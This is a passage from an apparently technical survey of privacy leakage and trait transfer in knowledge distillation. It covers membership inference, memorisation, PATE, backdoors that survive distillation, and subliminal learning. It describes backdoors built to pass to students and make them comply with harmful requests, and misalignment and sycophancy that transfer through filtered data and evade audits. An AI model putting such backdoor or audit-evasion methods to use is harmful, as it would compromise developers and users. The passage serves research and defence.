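Each record a student sees gives it one equation in the weights of a linear teacher, so it needs about as many records as the teacher has weights, $d$, to recover the teacher exactly. This number is the identifiability threshold. A linear teacher can memorise at most about $2d$ random labels, so the student can recover all the memorised records only if it sees more than half of them. For example, suppose a teacher with 1,600 weights has memorised 2,400 records. A student that sees 80% of them has 1,920 equations for 1,600 unknowns, so it recovers the teacher exactly, along with the labels of the 480 records it never saw.

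In experiments with 1,600 weights and $\rho = 0.8$, students' accuracy on held-out records passed 99% when $n/d$ was about 1.26, close to the predicted 1.25. Below the threshold, students still did better than chance.

With more classes, the teacher has more weights and can memorise more random labels. Each soft label also contains more numbers, so the number of records needed to identify the teacher stays about the same. Networks with a hidden layer behaved less smoothly, and some students memorised the soft labels they were trained on but recovered only part of the held-out data. With more records, their accuracy on held-out data first fell, then jumped to 100% when they began to match the teacher's function.

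Behrens and Zdeborová also tested GPT-2, an older language model. They fine-tuned a teacher on 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with one of 1,000 random classes. Students that trained on 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences correctly classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the rest, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Having enough equations to solve for the weights can't explain these results, because the largest student training set supplied at most 4.8 million numbers and even the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights. Teacher and student had the same architecture and were both pretrained, which may have made the teacher's solution easier to find.

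In the smaller networks, setting the lowest probabilities in each soft label to zero reduced accuracy on held-out records. Behrens and Zdeborová therefore suspect that top-K labels may not pass on memorised information. All their data was synthetic, and the students trained on other records from the teacher's training set, which a real student might not have.

### Membership inference against students

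Merely revealing that a record was in the training data can be harmful. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, anyone who finds out that a person's record was included learns that person's diagnosis. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a record was in the training data. Some researchers proposed distillation as a defence, because the student can be trained on public data instead of the private records.

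Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, tested that defence. In their attack, the attacker trains many imitation teachers, half with the target record and half without it, and distils each into a student. The attacker then looks at the logit each student gives to the record's correct class and fits a bell curve to each half. If $s$ is the real student's logit for that class, the evidence that the teacher trained on the record is

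$$\Lambda = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(s)}{p_{\text{out}}(s)}$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the two curves. A high value suggests that the record was in the teacher's training data.

In principle, a student that learns about the private data only from its teacher can't reveal more than the teacher does. Attacks were less accurate against students on average, but the protection varied widely between records. For 5% of the records in each dataset, distillation reduced the attack's accuracy by less than 8 percentage points for CIFAR-10 photographs, less than 5 for shopping records and less than 4 for hospital records.

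In one example, the private record was a photograph of a red parrot, labelled "bird". The attack used predictions on ten other images, all from the student's training set, to determine with 73% accuracy whether the parrot had been in the teacher's data. Only two of the ten showed birds. The others had similar red colours, and training on the parrot had slightly raised the teacher's "bird" score for them. Across CIFAR-10, most of the useful information was in the score for the private record's class on a few student images, and a hard label would usually discard that score.

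Near-duplicates of private records in the student's data made attacks more successful. Temperature had a milder effect. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, lowering it from 4 to 0.1 cut the share of records detected to about a quarter. The attack takes a lot of computation, since it normally used 100 imitation models, and its stronger version requires the student's training inputs. The results are therefore better evidence of what a well-equipped attacker could learn than of what a casual user would.

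Language models show a similar pattern. In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) trained teachers on 5,500 private instructions, then distilled them with six methods on 5,500 different instructions. They measured attacks by AUC, the chance that an attack rates a randomly chosen private record as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen outside record. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For students with 1.3 billion parameters, the best attack scored between 0.64 and 0.83, depending on the distillation method.

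Attacks were much weaker when false alarms had to be rare. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, attacks on the largest GPT-2 students detected only 7.4% of private records on average. Smaller students leaked less, as did students trained with reverse rather than forward KL. Training on more student-written text increased leakage, raising the AUC of one attack from 0.76 to 0.83, so on-policy distillation isn't automatically safer.

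Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, found that attacks had similar overall accuracy against teachers and students. But the attacks correctly identified training records more often in students, and records outside the training data more often in teachers. An attack that classifies more records as training data when aimed at students would produce the same pattern, so this doesn't mean that students contain more private information than their teachers.

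### What distilled language models memorise

A more serious leak occurs when a model can recite a record. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, counted a passage as memorised if a model, given its first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. They fine-tuned a large teacher on a million web passages, then distilled it into a small student using soft labels on the same passages. They also trained a control model of the student's size on these passages without a teacher. The table shows the percentage of passages each model memorised.

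| Model | Pythia family | OLMo-2 family | Qwen-3 family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.33 | 8.90 | 3.45 |
| Control | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Soft-label student | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.26 |

The student memorised less than the control in every model family, although both had seen every passage. Ordinary training pushes the probability of each token towards 1, even where the model is too small to have learned why that token follows. A soft label lets the student stay uncertain about such tokens. Borkar and colleagues looked at 696 passages that the Pythia teacher and control had memorised and the student had not. The control gave these passages high probability even though its predictions were uncertain, while the student gave them low probability.

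Most of the passages the student memorised were easy to memorise. The teacher and the control had both memorised 676 of the student's 706 passages, and these 676 tended to be repetitive and predictable. The student memorised only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the control had not.

The researchers could also predict which passages a student would memorise, using only how well a passage compresses and how predictable it is to the teacher. When they removed the 706 passages and distilled again, the new student memorised four passages.

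### When a hard label contains the record

Borkar and colleagues then trained another Pythia student on hard labels. The teacher continued each passage from its first 50 tokens, always choosing its most probable token, and the student trained on the result. This student also memorised 0.07% of the passages, but 50 of them were ones the teacher had memorised and the control had not, compared with 18 for the soft-label student. The paper describes this as a 2.7-fold increase.

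The finding is compatible with the experiments with random labels, where only soft labels leaked, because the students in the two studies were trained on different data. Behrens and Zdeborová tested records that were missing from the student's data, and hard labels for other records carried no information about them. In the Pythia experiment, the teacher was given the opening of every record. Whenever it had memorised the passage, it produced the private text, and the student then trained on that text as if it were correct. The test used the same 50-token openings. The result therefore measures how well students avoid memorising text they are trained on, and it can't show whether a record would reach a student that was never trained on it.

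The numbers are also small, at 50 and 18 passages in a million, and the two students trained on different text as well as different types of label. The soft-label student used the original passages, and the hard-label student used the teacher's continuations. Even so, the result shows that hard labels do not always leak less. They remove the faint traces of other records that soft labels carry, but they offer no protection if the teacher's answer is itself a private record.

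The same distinction explains why results on temperature seem to conflict. Borkar and colleagues found that a higher temperature reduced memorisation, but it increased leakage in the experiments with random labels and the parrot. A higher temperature flattens the target, so a student trained on the record is less likely to learn it word for word. It also raises the small probabilities on other inputs, which are the only source of information about the record for a student that was not trained on it.

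Other studies find that teacher-written text can carry private records. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the method that trained students on the teacher's text leaked most when attacks had to keep false alarms rare. On one family of models, attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate detected 67% more private records with this method than with the others. The researchers attribute this to teachers repeating sentences from their private data, although they didn't isolate the effect of hard labels.

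Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained student models on a teacher's translations instead of the original human ones. Only 18.4% of the original translations appeared in the students' training data, but the students reproduced the originals 3.4% more often than control models trained directly on them. Of the translations each model reproduced, the share it could produce in full after seeing at most three-quarters of the source sentence was 57% higher for students than for controls.

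This differs from the web-text experiment, where the hard-label student memorised less than half as much as the control. One possible reason is that the translation teacher reproduced far more of its training data than the Pythia teacher did. The translation students also memorised the teacher's output. One student, given part of a source text about the Dominican electrical industry, added the name of a website that appeared only in the rest of the text.

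Developers often use more general prompts, which make the teacher less likely to reproduce a record. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, fine-tuned a language model on film reviews or news articles, then had it write new ones. An attacker with only the new text could identify training records with an AUC of 0.71 for reviews and 0.66 for news. The researchers also planted artificial records (canaries) in the training data. A canary had to appear eight times as often in that data to be as exposed through the new text as through access to the model. The model memorised very unusual canaries well but seldom echoed them in the new text.

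Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, used a student as the detector. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on a company's emails with 3,000 canaries added, sampled 100,000 new emails from it, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those. The second model gave higher probability to canaries the first had seen than to similar ones the first had not seen, and it could complete some of them. This method worked far better than searching the emails for telltale word pairs. It detected unusual canaries more easily than ordinary ones, but strings of completely random tokens were the hardest to detect.

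The researchers suggest that a canary can slightly shift word choices across many emails without appearing in any of them, and that this may be related to how students pick up traits from unrelated data. The leak was still much smaller than the leak from the fine-tuned model itself. The main tests also repeated each canary ten times, so canaries made up 6.4% of the training data, far more than a single person's record normally would.

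### Limiting leakage with noisy votes

None of these experiments can guarantee that a better attack would fail. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, proposed a form of distillation with a mathematical limit on what any attack could learn. The method, called PATE, divides the private data into separate parts and trains one teacher on each. To label a public example $x$, the teachers vote. The program adds random noise to the vote counts and gives the student only the winning class:

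$$f(x) = \arg\max_j \big\{ n_j(x) + \mathrm{Lap}(1/\gamma) \big\}$$

Here $n_j(x)$ is the number of votes for class $j$, and $\mathrm{Lap}(1/\gamma)$ is noise from a Laplace distribution, with smaller $\gamma$ giving more noise. Each record is in only one teacher's data, so adding or removing it can change at most one vote. If 200 of 250 teachers vote for "dog", one changed vote is very unlikely to affect the answer. If "dog" and "wolf" are tied, one vote could decide the answer, but the noise makes it hard to tell whether it did.

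Differential privacy makes this precise. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible outcomes, a training procedure $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. With $\varepsilon = 2$, including someone's record makes any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from that allowance.

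Each answer from the teachers uses up some privacy. One label costs at most $2\gamma$, and a standard bound for $T$ labels is

$$\varepsilon = 4T\gamma^2 + 2\gamma\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}$$

For 100 handwritten digits, with $\gamma = 0.05$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this gives 5.8. Papernot and colleagues reduced it to 2.04 by accounting for how strongly the teachers agreed on each digit. The student, which also learned from unlabelled images, reached 98.0% accuracy. Once it is trained, people can query it or inspect its weights without further privacy loss, as long as the teachers stay secret.

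Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, switched to Gaussian noise and had the teachers answer only when enough of them agreed. Disputed answers weaken the privacy guarantee most and are the most likely to be wrong, so skipping them improves both privacy and accuracy. The table compares the resulting students with models trained directly on the private data.

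| Task | Labels used | $\varepsilon$ | Student accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| House numbers | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Income from census data | 524 | 1.90 | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| Printed characters, 150 classes | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |

The last task needed 5,000 teachers and still lost almost 7 points of accuracy. A variant that skipped questions the student could already answer lowered $\varepsilon$ to 0.84, with 73.2% accuracy. PATE limits the influence of any one record, but errors or biases that most of the teachers share still win the vote and reach the student.

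Voting is awkward for language models, which choose from a huge vocabulary at every position. An alternative is to train a single teacher with differential privacy. Any student distilled from it then has the same guarantee, as long as the private data isn't used again. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025), students with 1 billion parameters matched private teachers with 3 billion at assigning diagnostic codes. At $\varepsilon = 6$, the student scored 0.330 and the teacher 0.321, both low on a scale where 1 is perfect. *DP-OPD* (2026) notes that such methods usually require private training of a large model and a separate stage for generating data. It instead builds differential privacy into on-policy distillation.

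### Why many backdoors vanish and some survive

A backdoor is also hidden knowledge about particular inputs, but someone has planted it deliberately. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier backdoors in language models mostly did not pass from teacher to student. A simple explanation is that the distillation loss trains the student to match the teacher's labels on the transfer data, meaning the inputs used for distillation. A well-hidden backdoor barely changes the teacher's behaviour unless the trigger is present. If the transfer data never activates the backdoor, the labels look almost the same as a clean teacher's, and the student has little to copy.

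The memorised parrot left traces on similar images because nobody had tried to confine its influence. But someone planting a backdoor wants ordinary outputs to look normal, and the better they succeed, the less the student can learn about the backdoor from those outputs.

The protection fails if ordinary transfer data activates the backdoor even slightly. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), a study of image models, states that a trigger passes to the student only if it occurs naturally in the transfer data. De Muri and colleagues showed that partial overlap can be enough for language models. In four model families, they produced backdoors that survived distillation because parts of the trigger appeared in ordinary text. Some of these backdoors made the student comply with harmful requests, and others changed the content of its answers.

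The condition is a good guide, but it can have exceptions. If soft labels determined the teacher completely, as in the linear example, the student would inherit the teacher's response to every input, including a trigger that never appeared in the student's training data. Most earlier backdoors failed to transfer, which suggests that the soft labels used in ordinary distillation of language models are far from determining the teacher completely.

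Distillation therefore does not reliably remove an untrusted teacher's backdoors. A developer who chooses every training input may still end up with a backdoored student, because many developers use the same public datasets and an attacker can guess what those contain. Inspecting the inputs may not help, since each one can be harmless and the teacher's response to it can still pass on the backdoor. To rule out a backdoor, a developer needs to know who trained the teacher and on what data, as well as what the student learned from.

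## How outputs unrelated to a task can teach the task

The student that revealed the red parrot was trained on photographs and the teacher's scores for "bird", but a student can also learn its teacher's task from meaningless outputs on inputs of pure noise. Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated this with a small digit classifier in the 2025 paper that introduced subliminal learning (published in *Nature* in 2026). The paper is better known for its experiments on language models, but the digit classifier is much easier to analyze.

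### Learning digits from noise

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times. Their network has two hidden layers of 256 units and 13 outputs. Ten outputs stand for the digits, and the other three have no assigned meaning. The procedure has four steps:

1. Teacher and student start with the same random weights.
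2. The teacher trains on labelled digits, and only its ten digit outputs count in the loss.
3. The student trains to match the teacher's three extra outputs on 60,000 images of random noise.
4. The experimenters test the student's ten digit outputs on real digits.

Guessing would be 10% accurate. Cloud and colleagues' student exceeded 50%, and Kitkana and Arora's averaged 55.3%, with individual runs between 26% and 76%. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used a network with one hidden layer. The student reached 75.2% when it shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.5% when it did not.

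The teacher's training never adjusts the weights that produce the extra outputs, but these outputs still change because the network calculates them from the same hidden layers as the digit outputs. The student's digit outputs change for the same reason. When Li and colleagues froze the output weights and trained only the student's hidden layer, the student still reached 73.1% accuracy. But in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), students stayed close to 10% when training adjusted only the constants that a network adds at each unit.

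### Why one small step helps

A theorem by Cloud and colleagues explains the direction of the effect. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) rederives the theorem for squared error.

Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights, and suppose that training moves the teacher by a small step $d$, to $\theta_0 + d$. Let $f(\theta)$ be a list of the extra outputs on all the noise images. The Jacobian $J$ records how much each of these outputs changes when each weight changes slightly, so the teacher's outputs shift by about $Jd$:

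$$f(\theta_0 + d) \approx f(\theta_0) + Jd$$

The student starts at $\theta_0$ and tries to reduce the squared error $\tfrac12\|f(\theta) - f(\theta_0+d)\|^2$. At the start, the gradient of this error is about $-J^\top J d$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the student's weights by

$$s = \eta\, J^\top J d$$

The inner product of the two movements shows whether they point in a similar direction:

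$$d^\top s = \eta\, d^\top J^\top J d = \eta\,\|Jd\|^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length is never negative, so the student's step can't point away from the teacher's. The two steps are at right angles only if $Jd = 0$, meaning that, to a first approximation, the teacher's training left the extra outputs unchanged on the noise images.

If the teacher took a single gradient step of size $\varepsilon$ on its digit loss, then $d$ is $-\varepsilon$ times the gradient of that loss. The student's step changes its own digit loss by about $-(\eta/\varepsilon)\|Jd\|^2$, so the student gets better at digits, or at least no worse, without seeing any. The proof holds for any outputs and any inputs, not just digits and noise.

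The theorem covers only one small step by a student that starts with the same parameters as the teacher. The Jacobian changes as the student moves, so later steps may not help. A student that starts elsewhere has a different Jacobian, and its outputs differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the teacher's training, so its step could help or hurt. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a benefit of any particular size, so the student could move almost entirely in irrelevant directions and improve too little to measure.

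### An example with two hidden units

Suppose a network multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $w_1$ to get hidden unit 1 and by $w_2$ to get hidden unit 2. Both weights start at 1. The teacher's class output and extra output both equal hidden unit 1, which is $w_1 x$. Training on the class output raises the teacher's $w_1$ to 1.2, so the extra output for $x = 1$ also rises from 1 to 1.2.

A student with the same connections now trains on the extra output alone. That output is 0.2 too low for $x = 1$, so training raises $w_1$ to 1.2. This also changes the student's class output to $1.2x$, the same as the teacher's.

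Now suppose the student's extra output reads unit 2, while its class output still reads unit 1. Training raises $w_2$ to 1.2 and leaves $w_1$ at 1. The student then matches the teacher's extra output exactly, but its class output is unchanged.

The starting value of $w_1$ matters less than the connections. If both of the student's outputs depend on unit 1 but $w_1$ starts at 0.3, enough training still brings it to 1.2. In a real network, each output depends on a different mixture of all the hidden units, so the overlap is usually partial. In *zroe1's shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer zroe1 suggests, based on a similar linear model, that each extra output teaches the student roughly one direction the teacher has learned, but calls this picture speculative.

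### Which parts have to match

Brockers and colleagues tested each part of the starting point separately. When they gave the student new random weights in both hidden layers, it learned less efficiently, but it still learned digits if there were enough extra outputs. Students also learned when they had one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher, and a convolutional student learned from a fully connected teacher. But when the student had new random weights for the digit outputs, it did no better than chance, no matter how many extra outputs it matched.

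The explanation resembles the two-unit example. Each extra output is a fixed random mixture of the teacher's hidden activations. To match enough of these mixtures on enough images, the student has to build similar activations, which its digit outputs can use. The student's digit weights receive no training, so this works only if they start close to the teacher's. The weights for the extra outputs are trained and can partly correct a mismatch with the teacher's, although replacing them with new random ones severely weakened the effect.

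These results contradict Li and colleagues' conclusion that a shared starting point is strictly necessary. Redrawing all of a student's starting weights normally changes its output weights too, which would be enough to explain why their student failed. Tang and colleagues found that animal preferences can pass between language models with different starting weights, although usually much more weakly when the student trains on sampled text.

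Transfer can fail even when the teacher and student have a fully shared starting point. When Brockers and colleagues made the last hidden layer very wide, teachers stayed accurate but students' accuracy collapsed. This happened mainly because the students' weights for the extra outputs drifted randomly and gradually stopped matching the teachers'.

### Over many steps

Kitkana and Arora tested whether later training steps keep helping the student recognise digits. At each step, they compared the gradient of the loss on the extra outputs with the gradient of the digit loss on labelled images the student never trained on, both taken at the student's current weights. The cosine between the two gradients was positive on 78% of steps, but it averaged only 0.0075, where 1 would mean identical directions. Two random directions in a space with about 270,000 dimensions, one for each of the network's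 weights, typically have a cosine about 0.002 above or below zero. The student's few hundred steps were therefore almost unrelated to digit recognition, but they slightly favoured it on average, and this small bias added up.

The researchers then removed that bias. Whenever the distillation gradient $g$ had a positive inner product with the digit gradient $h$, they replaced it with

$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g^\top h}{\|h\|^2}\,h$$

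which is at right angles to $h$. Accuracy fell from 55.3% to 10.1%, although the student matched the extra outputs just as well as before. This is good evidence that the alignment causes the learning. The test is somewhat lopsided, though, because it removes the parts of each update that help with digits and keeps those that harm. The digit loss in fact rose markedly during training. The method is also impractical as a defence, since the developer would need to know the unwanted behaviour in advance and have data to measure it.

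The student's accuracy also depends on how far the teacher moves from its starting point. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) varied the teacher's learning rate and found that accuracy first rose and then fell as this distance grew. A larger movement gives a clearer signal, but eventually the approximation behind the theorem stops holding, and the student can match the extra outputs through changes that have little to do with digits.

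### Liminal training

If a student picks up a trait mainly early in training, a penalty on early changes might prevent it. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, propose a method based on this idea, which they call liminal training. It adds a term to the usual loss that keeps the student close to the base model:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda(t)\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_{\text{base}}^{(T)}\,\|\,q^{(T)}\big)$$

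The temperature $T$ is 2. The weight $\lambda(t)$ is 1 during the first pass through the data and then falls steadily to zero.

The experiments used five language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A prompt made the teachers favour an animal, and they wrote either number sequences or solutions to school mathematics problems. The table shows average changes from the base model, in percentage points.

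| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Liminal training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of naming the animal, after number sequences | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Probability of naming the animal, after mathematics solutions | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Accuracy on mathematics problems | +23.0 | +22.2 |

Liminal training reduced accuracy gains slightly on average, but the effect varied between models. Llama 3 8B gained 7.3 points less than with ordinary fine-tuning, while three of the other models gained at least as much. Applying the penalty early in training worked better than applying it near the end.

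In the digit experiment, liminal training did little to stop the student from learning digits. When Kitkana and Arora applied the penalty to the student's extra outputs, the student still reached 49.0% accuracy, compared with 55.3% without the penalty. The penalty weakened the alignment between the gradients during the first pass but did not remove it. As the penalty faded, the student learned digits faster and nearly caught up with the student trained without it.

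A similar delay could account for part of the benefit in language models. Yanagisawa and colleagues averaged the animal's probability over all of training because it often rose and then fell again. That average would drop even if the student just learned the preference later. Delay is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since in the example they plot, the probabilities stayed close to those of a model trained without any animal preference. But a developer who uses the method should check the finished model as well as the average.

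### The kernel account

Li and colleagues' theory follows the effect of one noise image on the student's answer for one digit image. Let $g(x)$ be the activations of the last hidden layer for image $x$, and let $J_g(x)$ be their Jacobian. For a digit image $x$ and a noise image $u$, the kernel

$$K(x,u) = J_g(x)\,J_g(u)^\top$$

measures how much a weight change that alters the activations for $u$ also alters those for $x$. Let $W_c$ and $W_e$ be the weights that turn activations into class outputs and extra outputs. If teacher and student start together and each takes one step, of size $\eta_T$ and $\eta$, the student's class logits change by approximately

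$$\Delta z(x) \approx \eta\,\eta_T\, M M^\top\big(-\nabla_z \ell\big), \qquad M = W_c\,K(x,u)\,W_e^\top$$

Here $-\nabla_z \ell$ is the direction in which the logits should move to make the right answer more likely. Multiplying by $MM^\top$ can shrink or tilt this direction but can't reverse it, so the result agrees with Cloud and colleagues' theorem.

The formula also gives two predictions. $M$ has one column for each extra output, so few extra outputs should restrict what the student can learn from each noise image. And if $K(x,u)$ is zero, the student learns nothing about the digit from the noise image.

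In Li and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose sharply as they added extra outputs, then levelled off between five and ten outputs, with a maximum of about 83%. Brockers and colleagues reached a similar accuracy with a single extra output by using many more noise images. The two results are compatible because each image has its own kernel and can teach the student something different.

Li and colleagues also found that students learned more from random noise than from real digits, and even less or nothing from constant images and images with shuffled pixels. They attribute this to noise activating a wider range of hidden features. But the best kind of noise depends on the network. Brockers and colleagues had to use smoothly varying noise for convolutional students, because independent random pixels did not reliably activate their filters.

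To extend the account to language models, Li and colleagues used a teacher with a preference for cats. After training on the teacher's number sequences, a student named the cat its favourite animal 91% of the time. The rate was 63% after training on random gibberish and 34% after training on answers to medical questions. An unbiased model's rate was about 3%. The lower rate for medical text fits the theory, but gibberish is arguably less constrained than numbers, so the theory doesn't obviously explain why numbers worked better.

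For training over many steps, the theory splits each update into a part that keeps the helpful $MM^\top$ form and parts caused by changing weights and by other training images. Li and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that the parts from changing weights and other images average out over time. This fits the weak, persistent alignment that Kitkana and Arora measured.

### Ordinary outputs and larger models

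Developers rarely distil from meaningless outputs on noise, and ordinary task outputs may reveal less about the teacher's other behaviour. Zhang and Chen tested ordinary outputs using networks trained to recognise both digits and clothing. They retrained the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. They then trained a student, starting from the unaltered network, to match only the teacher's digit outputs on digit images.

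A very small fully connected student made the clothing mistake about 41% as often as its teacher, and convolutional students almost never made it. Larger fully connected networks passed on less than small ones, but a simulated quantum network passed on 95% of the effect. Zhang and Chen estimated that the teacher's digit outputs reflected about 11% of the relevant change in its weights for the small fully connected network, 73% for the quantum one and close to zero for the convolutional ones. The extra outputs in Cloud and colleagues' experiment are therefore unusually revealing, and conventional networks may pass on much less through the outputs of a separate task.

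A language model's next-token probabilities can pass on part of a task even when the text is unrelated to it. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter teacher learned a numerical function whose answers consist of four integers. It then continued lists of unrelated words, and a filter removed any text that contained digits. A student trained on the teacher's logits for these lists always answered in the right format. For one of the four integers, its answers accounted for 31% of the variation in the correct values, compared with 8% for a simple linear fit. This is far below the teacher's average of 92%, but the student had never seen an example of the function. Training without the logits did not transfer the function.

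### Where the signal sits

The theorem suggests a way to predict transfer before training a student. Someone with access to the teacher's weights before and after its training can calculate $d$, and the student's first update $s$ takes little computation. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, calls the cosine between them coverage:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{d^\top s}{\|d\|\,\|s\|}$$

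Across 54 kinds of noise in the digit experiment, coverage correlated strongly with the students' eventual accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.95. How well the student matched the extra outputs was not a useful predictor. Madl also predicted accuracy for five new kinds of noise in advance, with an average error of 5.9 percentage points. Madl had expected noise made of fine detail to teach little, but the accuracy predicted from coverage was 81.5%, and the student reached 82.5%.

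The check was unreliable in pretrained language models. Madl trained teachers to favour a particular word, such as "seven", then trained students to match the teachers' probabilities on random text. The loss left out the favoured word, so the students never received a target for it. Even so, the probability they gave the word on ordinary prompts rose from less than 0.0001 to about 0.5 in one model and 0.6 in another.

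The signal passed through related words. A language model's last layer stores a vector for each token, and the vectors for "six" and "eight" point in nearly the same direction as the one for "seven". When the student learned to raise the logits for "six" and "eight" as the teacher did, it also raised the logit for "seven". Madl confirmed this by editing the vector for "seven" to remove its overlap with its neighbours, which cut the probability of "seven" to below 0.001. Removing its overlap with an equal number of random directions had no effect.

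Pretrained models tend to arrange related words in similar ways whatever their starting weights, so this kind of transfer doesn't require a shared start. A check based on the starting point therefore misses what carries the signal. Madl compares three cases:

| What the student acquires | Where the signal sits | Is a shared start needed? | Does coverage predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recognition | Hidden layers | Yes | Very well |
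| Preference for a word | Token vectors in the last layer | No | Not reliably |
| Sycophancy | Mostly hidden layers | Partly | Only weakly |

After training, a scan of the student's outputs can detect a preference for a word by finding tokens with unusually high probabilities. Sycophancy has no such token. Madl measured it by comparing how often a model agreed with false and true statements. Students acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy even when the loss left out the words that signal agreement or correction. None of the four audits Madl tried detected it in either of two model families.

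## How traits pass through sampled text

Madl's student models learned from their teachers' probabilities, but language models also pick up traits from sampled text, such as lists of numbers. The theorem about a single small training step is consistent with this but doesn't show what in the text carries the trait.

### Numbers, code and reasoning traces

The language-model experiments of Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, follow one procedure:

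1. The experimenters give the teacher a trait, either by fine-tuning it or with a system prompt (a standing instruction, for example to love owls).
2. The teacher writes text in a narrow domain, such as continuations of number lists, computer code or worked solutions to mathematics problems.
3. A filter removes any text that refers to the trait.
4. The experimenters fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the remaining text.
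5. They ask the student questions that reveal the trait, such as what its favourite animal is.

They compared each student with the original model and with a control student, trained on numbers that the original model wrote without the system prompt. The control matters because training on numbers can itself change a model's favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues kept only number lists that followed a strict format. Tang and colleagues' adaptation of this filter allows one to ten whole numbers from 0 to 999, with the same separator throughout. When the trait was misalignment, Cloud and colleagues also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. For code, they dropped every answer containing the animal's name, then used a language model to look for subtler references. They kept reasoning traces only if the final answer was correct and the reasoning looked aligned.

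Students still came to favour their teacher's animal or tree more than either comparison model did. In the misalignment experiments, fine-tuning on insecure code had made the teacher broadly misaligned. Students trained on its filtered reasoning traces gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while students of aligned teachers did not.

Rates vary widely across later experiments of the same kind. Tang and colleagues used copies of Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters. After prompts such as "My favorite animal is the", students of dog-loving teachers gave "dog" an average probability of 73%, compared with 1% for controls. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Students of a cat-loving teacher named a cat as an animal they loved in 42% of answers, compared with 8% for the original model.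 Students of a cat-hating teacher also named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, so they seem to have learned the topic of cats without the teacher's attitude to them. The result was different for the colour crimson. Students named it as their favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and in 3% when the teacher hated it.

Some of Cloud and colleagues' experiments produced little or no transfer. With the open model Qwen2.5-7B, they found transfer for only four animals (cat, penguin, panda and phoenix). In GPT-4.1 nano, shuffling the teacher's numbers among its answers greatly weakened the effect. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher had no reliable effect on a Qwen2.5 student, and most pairs of different GPT models showed no reliable transfer either. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which were probably trained from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly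 trained model).

Cloud and colleagues also failed to detect the traits reliably by reading the data, asking a language model to classify it, or placing it in a model's prompt. They concluded that the text contains patterns specific to one model, and that transfer requires a shared base model. The later version in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), also allows for transfer between base models that are "behaviourally matched".

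### Divergence tokens

If an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher continue the same list, they will usually choose the same next number, which says nothing about either animal. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) traced the signal to the divergence tokens, the rare positions $t$ where

$$\arg\max_v\, p_{\text{owl}}(v \mid y_{<t}) \;\neq\; \arg\max_v\, p_{\text{cat}}(v \mid y_{<t})$$

To test the idea, they left these tokens out of the student's loss. According to Amjith and colleagues, this removed most of the transfer.

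Schrodi and colleagues also found evidence against token entanglement, an earlier explanation by Zur and colleagues. A model's output layer has fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens, so raising the probability of "owl" can also raise that of an unrelated number such as "087". According to this explanation, learning to write "087" would then make "owl" more likely. But traits still transferred after Schrodi and colleagues excluded the entangled numbers.

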